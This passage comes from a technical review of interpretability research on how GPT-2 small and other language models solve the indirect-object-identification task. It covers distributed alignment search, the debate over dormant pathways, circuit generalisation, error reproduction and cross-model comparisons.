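| IO and S1 trade places | John and Nick, then Nick | Nick, second | place | place |
| IO and S2 trade places | Nick and John, then John | John, second | name and place | name only |
| both | John and Nick, then John | John, first | name only | name and place |

The last two descriptions are the wrong way round. Wang and colleagues had it right: changing only the giver inverts both signals.

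A regression with those two rows mislabelled would give the wrong weights. With the 2022 averages, swapping the labels of the last two conditions leaves the name weight at 0.99 but moves the place weight from about 2.3 to −0.10. Mueller and colleagues obtained a place weight of 2.005, so their calculation almost certainly used the correct labels and only the description is wrong.

The appendix also defines the logit difference as S minus IO, the reverse of the main text. The main text must be right, because under the appendix's definition a value of 2.82 would mean that GPT-2 small normally gives the wrong name the higher logit.

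### Where the two variables sit, and how good the fit is

Mueller and colleagues then asked which parts of the four S-Inhibition Heads hold S_Pos and which hold S_Tok. To test a candidate part, they replaced its value with the one it takes on an altered prompt, then averaged the squared gap between the resulting logit difference and the algorithm's prediction.

They began with whole heads and tried every subset of the four. They report an alignment that places position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name in head 8.10. They then looked for smaller units inside the heads, using three methods that train on examples. The first selects individual numbers in the heads' output. The second selects principal components, the directions along which the output varies most. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new directions.

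| Unit | Squared error, place | Squared error, name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Selected principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Selected individual numbers | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |

A squared error of 2.2 means the predictions are typically off by about 1.5, the square root of 2.2. This is more than half the normal logit difference of 2.82 and larger in magnitude than the predictions of 1.29 and −1.19. So on a single prompt, the algorithm often can't predict which name the network will prefer after one signal is inverted.

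Much of this error probably arises because the algorithm predicts the same number for every prompt of a given kind, while the real logit difference varies from prompt to prompt. As measured in 2022, the standard deviation of the logit difference was about 40% of its mean. If that percentage holds for MIB's prompts, the variation contributes about 1.3 to the squared error. If the standard deviation itself is the same, it contributes about 2.0. No choice of heads or directions could remove this part of the error, so the best scores in the table may be close to the lowest this algorithm can reach.

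Two of the three altered prompts invert the place and two invert the name. Inverting the place should move the logit difference by 4.01, so a patch with no effect would have a mean squared error of 10.7 plus the spread, or roughly 12 to 13. Patching three whole heads gives an error of 2.45, which is strong evidence that they carry the place.

Inverting the name should move the logit difference by only 1.54, so a patch that did nothing would score 1.6 plus the spread, somewhere between 2.8 and 3.6. Head 8.10 scores 2.82. On this rough estimate, assigning the name to 8.10 is at best slightly better than not assigning it at all.

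Using 7.9 as the name head instead of 8.10 would also have worked almost as well. Head 7.9 alone scores 2.80 on the name, slightly better than 8.10, and assigning the position to 7.3, 8.6 and 8.10 scores 2.52. The whole-head results support the claim that position is spread over several S-Inhibition Heads, but they give little reason to call 8.10 the name head.

DAS lowers the error on the name to 2.08, which suggests that the name occupies only part of the output of the heads that carry it. But DAS trains its directions to produce the predicted result, so a lower error alone doesn't show that the network uses those directions.

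### How DAS finds a direction

DAS treats a head's or layer's output as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A variable with two values, such as `S_first`, might correspond to a single direction v of length 1 in that space. To copy the variable from a source prompt to a base prompt, the experimenter changes only how far the base activation extends along v:

new activation = base activation + (v · source activation − v · base activation) × v

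Everything perpendicular to v keeps its base value. DAS starts with a random v, applies this patch to many pairs of prompts, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts v to bring the output closer to the prediction, while the network's weights stay fixed. For more complex variables, DAS trains several perpendicular directions together. Mueller and colleagues used 32 for each of S_Pos and S_Tok.

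Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained one direction, v, for `S_first` at END. They trained v to raise the logit difference when the two prompts agreed on position and to lower it when they disagreed. They tested v on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so a direction that worked only for particular names would have failed.

### A direction that switches on a dormant pathway

The objection of Makelov, Lange and Nanda is that such a patch can produce the right behaviour by a route that the network never uses. They demonstrate it with a tiny network that copies its input. From an input x it computes three hidden values:

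h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The output depends on h3, which carries x. The value h1 also carries x, but nothing uses it. The value h2 is always 0, though a nonzero value would change the output. In their terms, h1 is disconnected and h2 is dormant.

We can patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source is (5, 0, 5). They differ by 4 along h1 and 0 along h2, and the patch splits this difference equally between the two, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied h3. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction holds x, but h3 never changed and the effect came entirely from h2, which is 0 in normal use.

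MLP layers have more than enough dimensions for this to happen. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and maps their activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. If a direction in those dimensions happens to vary with the position of S, it can combine with a dormant direction that could influence the answer.

To see whether this happens in practice, the team ran DAS on the neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers, and on the residual stream at END after layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. The prompts in each test pair differed only in the position of S, so a successful patch should make the network answer with S. The drop is the share of the normal logit difference that the patch removes. At 100% the two names have equal logits on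 average, and above that S has the higher logit.

| What the patch replaces | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped to S |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, only the part the MLP's output reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, only the part the Name Movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

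Replacing the whole MLP makes the network slightly more confident in the right name, so the layer normally contributes nothing to flipping the answer. Yet replacing a single trained direction inside it removes almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappears when the unread part of the direction is removed, as the toy network suggests. The team also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DAS had located something the MLP learned.

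The direction in the residual stream behaves differently, in that removing the part that the Name Movers' queries can't read has little effect. The team also calculated, without using DAS, the direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-Inhibition Heads write along the trained direction, and nothing at END can bypass the residual stream, so a dormant pathway running alongside it is much less likely. Together, these checks are evidence that the network uses this variable, which the 74.8% alone would not have established.

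In 2022, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of −0.99 when only the place was inverted, a drop of about 128%, close to the 123.6% here. These averages don't show how often the answer flips, which here was only 54.8% of the time. So when the whole stream at END after layer 8 is copied from a sentence with the other place, `S_first` predicts the network's answer only a little more than half the time. Copying only the trained direction flips more answers, which means that the rest of the stream, when copied too, pulls back towards the original answer.

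### The reply

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a good representation will usually include some of this ignored variation, and finding it should not disqualify the representation.

Wu and colleagues' counterexample uses the same toy network and the direction h3, which everyone agrees is the right one. The output depends only on 2 × h2 + h3, so the direction h3 = (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from 5 into 1 along h3 gives 5. Patching along only the part that affects the output gives 1.8, which keeps 20% of the change. The test that identified the MLP direction as an illusion would therefore classify h3 as one too.

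This result depends on a choice of scale. The calculation uses the readable part at its own short length, while the patching formula calls for a direction of length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the same part turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. (Wu and colleagues remark that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic goes the other way.)

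The rescaled test doesn't prove the other side right, because the direction between h1 and h2 also scores 5. The toy network outputs a single number, so it has only one readable direction, and the readable part of every candidate lies along it. The network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. The MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there, and the −8% for the whole layer involves no splitting.

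Their other objection is about the measure, since they judge an alignment by its interchange intervention accuracy. The MLP patches in the table flipped between 0.0% and 4.2% of answers, on a task where GPT-2 small is right 91.6% of the time. In earlier work with DAS on a larger model, Wu and colleagues had seen accuracies around 85%. They took 4% to mean that DAS had found nothing, in which case it gave no misleading result and there was no illusion to explain.

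They add that a large percentage drop in logit difference can leave the answer unchanged. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by 50% but the answer stays the same. That is true, but IOI is far from this case. A 46.7% drop from a logit difference of 3.5 takes "Mary" from about 33 times as probable as "John" to about 6 times. Several components contribute to this task, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda point out that three effects of that size together would change the answer.

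So the two teams agree that the layer-8 MLP does not carry the position of S. They disagree about whether DAS appeared to find it there, and that depends on whether one counts flipped answers or shifted logits. Geiger, an author of the reply, is also an author of the later version of the original paper, published at ICLR in 2024.

### The place of S at seven locations

Wu and colleagues also ran their own search for `S_first`, fitting one DAS direction at each of seven points in every layer, all at END. In layer 8 they found:

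| Location in layer 8 | Answers that match the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | about 11% |
| Output of the attention heads | about 48% |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | about 69% |
| MLP neurons | about 4% |
| MLP input and MLP output | 0% |

This fits the 2022 circuit. The 11% on entry is consistent with the two S-Inhibition Heads in layer 7 having already written to END, and the layer 8 heads supply most of the rest. The recipient's name becomes available at END from layer 9, where the Name Movers begin. A method that didn't start from the circuit therefore supports the order of the two steps, position first and then name.

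They also tried single heads. No head in layer 8 scored above 0% alone, and 8.6 and 8.10 together stayed below 20%, although leaving out either of them lowered the combined result most. They concluded that the variable is spread across many heads, but their measure exaggerates the spread. A head that moves the logit difference halfway to zero flips no answers and scores 0%, the same as a head that does nothing. Counting flips kept the MLP direction from misleading them, but it also hides partial contributions, which MIB's squared error measures.

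The same problem affects their claim that the variable appears only at layer 8. They fitted one direction across all 16 tokens before END at layer 7 and matched only 3% of answers. But the position signal comes mostly from earlier heads, which write at the second "John". By layer 7, heads 7.3 and 7.9 are copying it to END, so a patch at the earlier tokens can affect only what the remaining heads read, and this partial effect would flip few answers.

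### When the search can fit anything

DAS assumes that a variable corresponds to one or a few directions in the activations, though the definition of a causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when the map between activations and variables can be any reversible function.

They prove that any algorithm can then be fitted perfectly to any network, given some conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every answer is reachable from some activation in each layer, and that the network solves the task. The argument runs roughly as follows:

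1. If activations keep all the information about the input, a flexible enough map can calculate the algorithm's variable from them and store it in a slot of its own.
2. Swapping that slot between two prompts creates a combination that no real prompt produces.
3. There are only countably many such combinations, but uncountably many activations lead to any given answer.
4. The map can therefore send each new combination to an unused activation that gives the answer the algorithm wants.

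Step 4 makes the result worthless as evidence about the network, since the map itself does the algorithm's work.

The experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks of up to eight layers to fit the ABAB/ABBA algorithm to the middle layer of several Pythia models, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. The models ranged from 31 to 410 million parameters. Only those with 160 and 410 million learned IOI, but the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all of them. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in randomly initialised models. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models scored somewhat lower than their untrained versions.

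The model with 410 million parameters began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every snapshot, including those from before then. Linear maps, the kind DAS uses, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their match roughly followed the model's performance on the task. This gives some support to the linear results for GPT-2 small, but the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so even they may learn some of the answer. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but say they can't justify the preference formally.

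Testing on new names separates the two kinds of fit more clearly. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, so the map had presumably memorised how to handle particular names. The direction that Makelov, Lange and Nanda found in GPT-2 small's residual stream flipped 74.8% of answers on names and templates not used in training. They also saw overfitting when they trained DAS on only a few names. The experiments used different models, so the comparison is indirect, but a variable that records only the position of S should work for any pair of names.

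## Trying the algorithm on new sentences and other models

The DAS experiments used new names and templates, but each sentence still named one person twice and the other once. Sentences that name both people twice are a harder test, because the three steps give no answer for them.

### Naming Mary twice

Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about the recipient to make prompts like "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". As a control, they used the same templates but put John in the inserted sentence.

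| Prompts | Logit difference | Average probability of the IO name | S scores higher than IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard task | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

A second "Mary" removed about two thirds of the logit difference. The extra sentence alone doesn't explain this, since a third "John" made the model slightly more accurate. The team expected a drop from a model that relies on detecting duplicates, but its size doesn't follow from the three steps. If removing both names left the two equally likely, the logit difference would be near zero and the model would favor John about half the time. It still favored Mary on three prompts out of four.

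The team also noticed that on these prompts the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The original analysis could not have covered this, because neither its standard prompts nor its three-name prompts contain a second "Mary".

### A circuit that outperforms its model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the 26-head circuit itself on prompts of this kind. They generated 200 prompts for each row below and mean-ablated everything outside the circuit.

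| Mentions of Mary | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

If the circuit carried out the three steps, it should have failed on the prompts in the last two rows. Instead it kept almost all of its normal margin, while the full model lost most of its own. The model's 1.23 on prompts with three Marys matches the 2022 figure for two Marys only by coincidence, because the two teams wrote different sentences. Nainani and colleagues also report that the model gets the two-Mary prompts right about 89% of the time, but they calculated that figure by converting the average logit difference into a probability, not by counting correct answers.

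The circuit does well because of how the test works. Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". In the full model:

1. The Duplicate Token and Induction Heads act at both repeated names, so the second "Mary" and the second "John" both carry a sign of repetition.
2. At END, some S-Inhibition Heads split their attention between these two words.
3. The Name Movers then attend less to "Mary" as well as to "John", and the margin shrinks.

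In the test of the circuit:

1. The circuit includes the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads only at S2, the second "John", because on standard prompts that is where they matter.
2. Mean ablation replaces their output everywhere else, including at the second "Mary", so that word no longer carries a sign of repetition.
3. The S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to the second "John", the only name still marked as repeated.
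4. The Name Movers turn away from "John" and copy "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking. The experimenter must already know that John is the giver to decide which word counts as S2, so the ablation gives the circuit information that it is supposed to compute. The problem doesn't show on standard prompts because only one name repeats.

The attention weights support this account. In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much weight as "Mary". Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 5.9, which detect repetition, change in the same way. Two other S-Inhibition Heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. This probably explains why GPT-2 small still gets most of these prompts right, though it is unclear why those two heads attend more to "John".

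### Searching again with two Marys

To find out how the full model handles these sentences, the team repeated the 2022 path-patching search on them. They found the same Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads and no new ones, but the inputs differed. When they restored ten connections that carry information from the second "Mary" into the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads, the circuit's logit difference fell from 2.72 to 1.62. The full model's is 2.12, so the gap shrank only from 0.60 to 0.50. With three Marys, restoring another ten connections lowered the circuit's logit difference from 3.17 to 0.97, much closer to the model's 1.23.

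The new circuits contain all the heads of the original (100% node overlap), and 92% and 85% of their connections come from it. These percentages are high partly because the team started from the published circuit's 110 connections and only added to them, ending with 120 and 130. The 100% also depends on counting a head as one node wherever in the sentence it acts. Wang and colleagues counted each pair of a head and a position as a node, which makes a Duplicate Token Head acting at the second "Mary" a new node. Either way, GPT-2 small uses the same heads to detect the repetition of both names, which is expected because these heads respond to any repeated word.

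In prompts with two Marys, the model's logit difference averaged 2.83 when Mary came first in the opening pair of names and 1.20 when John did. The 2022 example of such a prompt names John first. If most prompts in that dataset do too, this could explain why the 2022 average was 1.23 rather than 2.12.

Nainani and colleagues suggest that head 2.2, a Previous Token Head, determines the choice between the two repeated names. It attends to whichever name came first about twice as strongly as to the other (0.56 against 0.27 when Mary is first). But this head feeds the Induction Heads, so a stronger signal about Mary should lead to more suppression of Mary and a smaller margin when she comes first. The observed margin is larger, so the head's role in the choice is still unproven.

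### Which rules survive

Two of the rival rules listed earlier cannot be the model's only rule. "Drop duplicates", even with a tie added for two Marys, predicts a margin near zero, but neither team found one. "Suppress the most frequent" predicts John when Mary appears three times, but the model favoured Mary by 1.23 on average.

"Not the last name", "not the subject" and the repaired version of "other place" all predict Mary on every one of these prompts, in both name orders. This matches the model's usual choice but doesn't explain why the margin falls with each extra Mary, or why the model chooses John 23.4% of the time in the 2022 test. Prompts that named Mary last would separate "not the subject" from the other two, but neither team used any.

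A mixture of two kinds of head fits the results best. Some heads respond to every repeated name, which pulls the model away from Mary when her name is repeated. Others, such as 7.3 and 7.9, mainly follow the second "John". This explanation describes the findings more than it predicts them, because a mixture with adjustable weights could fit many patterns. It would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the margin on a new kind of sentence.

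### Can the circuit reproduce the model's mistakes?

GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on the standard templates. The three steps always give the correct name, so they mispredict the model on every prompt where it prefers John. These prompts are so rare that they barely affect an average score.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 standard prompts and found 884 errors, where the model gave the S name a higher logit than the IO name. They then measured how often a circuit makes the same choice as the model, separately for the prompts the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

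| How the outside heads are replaced | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average over three-name prompts | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Output from one three-name prompt | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to match the model | 100.0% | 10.0% |

With only two candidate names, the circuit must be giving the correct answer whenever it doesn't repeat the full model's error. Under mean ablation, the 26 heads therefore answered correctly on about 85% of the prompts the full model got wrong, despite a faithfulness score of 96% on the team's scale. In the middle row, the circuit repeats more of the full model's errors, but it also gets more of the easy prompts wrong.

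The gap remained when the team compared the errors with correct answers that had equally small margins between the two names. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise just because errors are near-ties, where any small disturbance can change the answer. Circuits found by automated methods also showed the gap, including those from methods designed to match the model's full output whether or not it was right. The best of these reproduced 41.7% of the errors under mean ablation, using 6,498 connections.

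Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts. Starting from the published circuit, they added heads at particular positions when doing so reproduced more errors without losing many correct answers. The search added 63 pairs of a head and a position. They tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, which contained 225 errors:

| | Published circuit | With 63 additions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reproduced | 14.2% | 75.1% |
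| Correct answers reproduced | 99.34% | 98.93% |

Random additions of a similar structure reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors. Shifting the circuit's output towards the S name, by an amount that removed the same number of correct answers, reproduced 20.4%. The additions therefore make the circuit less accurate and also show which prompts the model gets wrong.

The team traced the 137 newly reproduced errors to two main causes. The first is the object being given. They replaced only the information that the added heads take from the object's position with what those heads would have received if the object were "snack". This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-Inhibition Heads' output at its earlier value, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads. These experiments support the 2022 guess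 that the object matters. They show that it affects the choice between two human names, but they don't show which aspect of its meaning is responsible.

The second cause is the name itself. The extension includes five heads in the first layer that act on the IO name and change how easily the Name Movers can find it. Copying only the resulting keys at that position into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the errors, while copying the keys at other positions reproduced none. In one example, the model chose Vanessa where Katie was correct. The three steps and the later versions with position as a variable treat all names alike, so they can't explain such errors.

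Reproducing these mistakes requires adding more than twice as many nodes as the original circuit had heads. A short algorithm can still summarise the model's usual behaviour, but it doesn't predict which prompts the model gets wrong.

### Failures on "the keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found a much larger effect of the object. They gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts with eight possible objects and counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model generated was the IO name. The model got 79.7% right. When the object was "the keys", it failed on 42 of 45 prompts (93.3%), compared with 7.5% for the other seven objects. Across five randomly generated sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was between 75% and 93.3%.

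They expected the failures to come from a sparse autoencoder feature in layer 8 that responds to cryptographic keys. It was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. But when they removed it from the residual stream, the model got two of the 45 prompts right, down from three. It was also the strongest correlate of failure in only one of the five sets. The feature responds to the word "keys", and the experiment doesn't suggest that it causes the failure.

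The "keys" failures probably include many cases where the model predicted something other than a name. "Gave the keys to" can easily continue with "the owner" or "the police", and the scoring counts "the" as a failure just as it counts "John". This is also why 79.7% can't be compared with the 99.3% from 2022, which scored only the two names. Zhang and colleagues studied a different kind of error, in which the model chooses the wrong one of the two names.

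### Five retrained copies of GPT-2 small

So far, all the evidence about which heads do what comes from one set of weights. Training the same architecture from a different random starting point gives a different network, which may solve the task another way. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and found a small set of heads that act directly on the output, though not all of them attended to the two names.

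*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture from Stanford's Mistral project, which shared one training recipe and differed only in their random seed. For each IOI prompt, the team made a second prompt that repeated the other name, then copied the output of a chosen set of heads at END from the second prompt into the first. They counted this as a success if the model then ranked the second prompt's answer above the first's.

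They selected the 14 most influential heads in each model and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each head alone and every pair of heads among all 144, in case the selection had missed a smaller solution. The last column shows the smallest set of heads that succeeded on more than 90% of the prompt pairs.

| Model | Accuracy on IOI | Best single head succeeds | Best pair succeeds | Smallest sufficient set |
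|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 8.7, 9.0 |

The three heads the search found in GPT-2 small are all S-Inhibition Heads, which redirect attention, even though the search did not start from the published circuit. Each retrained copy needs only two heads, one in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. Head numbers don't carry over between separately trained models, so head 8.6 in seed 343 has no special connection to head 8.6 in GPT-2 small. He and colleagues did not work out what each head in the copies does, and a head as late as layer 10 could be copying names directly.

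The difference between three heads and two should not be attributed to the seed, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on different data with a different recipe, and the copies also scale their attention scores differently. The five copies differ only in seed, and all of them need two heads at the 90% threshold. At 95%, seeds 49 and 343 need three and the other three still need two, so a statement such as "this model uses two heads" depends on the threshold. The number can also change within one training run. For seed 21, at the 95% threshold, it went from two to three and back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

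The team applied the same test to seven newer instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1 families, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters and 336 to 1,280 heads. On IOI, three to seven heads at END were enough to pass the 90% threshold in every model, so a few heads there can carry enough information to change the answer.

These experiments can't show whether that information is a name or a position. In the second prompt, Mary is the giver instead of John, so the repeated name and the place of its first mention both change. The swap also happens only at END, so it doesn't test how the copies detect repetition.

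### Name and position in six models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, compared models by the information they carry, regardless of which heads carry it. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a model's activations that is enough by itself to perform a task. Removing these directions breaks the model's performance. To find a core for IOI, Schiffman used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and looked for directions along which the activations differ within each pair and that affect the choice between the two names.

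The six models were GPT-2 small, medium and large, LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (9 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion). Schiffman could reverse the answer by flipping the activations along a core at END alone, which had 7 to 21 dimensions. Removing that core did much less damage, so the models must carry the information elsewhere too. Schiffman therefore extracted cores at both S2 and END. In GPT-2 small, the S2 core is about halfway through the network and the END core about three quarters of the way, roughly where the 2022 circuit detects the repeated name and redirects attention.

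Performance is measured by AUC, here the chance that the model's preference between the two names ranks a random pair of prompts with different answers in the right order. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the answers are reversed. On new names and sentence frames, keeping only the two cores gave an AUC of at least 0.998 in every model. Flipping either core alone brought it to 0.064 or lower. Removing both had these effects:

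| Model | Dimensions at S2 + END | AUC with both cores removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 14 + 2 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | 12 + 37 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 large | 24 + 38 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 32 + 35 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 | 64 + 79 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 | 60 + 48 | 0.68 |

Schiffman chose the core sizes so that removing the cores would lower the AUC to 0.55 or below on the original prompts. The AUC after removal is higher on new prompts, especially in the three larger models, so some information about the answer lies outside the cores.

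Next, Schiffman used ordinary activations to fit a linear map from each model's S2 core to its END core. When the S2 core was replaced with the one from the paired prompt, this map predicted between 61% and 87% of the change at END. A map from a different model, applied after aligning the two models' cores, predicted about 60% on average, compared with 77% for a model's own map. When the alignment used shuffled prompts, the figure fell to roughly zero.

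This is good evidence that the six models pass similar information from S2 to END, but weaker evidence that they use the same procedure to do it. If every model records at both S2 and END which name is repeated, aligning those records would let a map transfer between models even if the steps in between were very different. Together with the results on retrained copies, this evidence suggests that the task largely determines what information the model has to move, while training determines which heads move it.

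Another of Schiffman's experiments bears on whether that information is a name or a position. It separated the difference between a pair's two prompts at S2 into two parts. The first is the difference between the names, measured by giving the model each name alone. The second is what remains on average over many pairs, which doesn't depend on the names. Since both prompts open with the same names in the same order, this second part most likely indicates whether the repeated name came first or second.

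| What Schiffman added at S2 | AUC across the six models |
|---|---|
| The mark alone | 0.45 to 1 |
| The name difference alone | 0.31 to 0.98 |
| Both | below 0.03 |

Adding both the name and position signals reversed the answer in all six models, but adding either one alone did not do so reliably. The shared variable at S2 therefore combines name and position, which fits the two-variable version in MIB better than the version with `S_first` alone. The result also fits the 2022 findings on GPT-2 small, where the two signals had separate and roughly additive effects. The signals' relative weights may differ between models, and the ranges in the table don't show which model produced which score.

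The mark could also record which side of "and" the name was on, or its distance from S2, because all of these change together when the other name is repeated. Separating them in LLaMA-3.1 or Qwen2.5 would require running the prompts that separated them in GPT-2 small, such as the one about "Mary alongside John".
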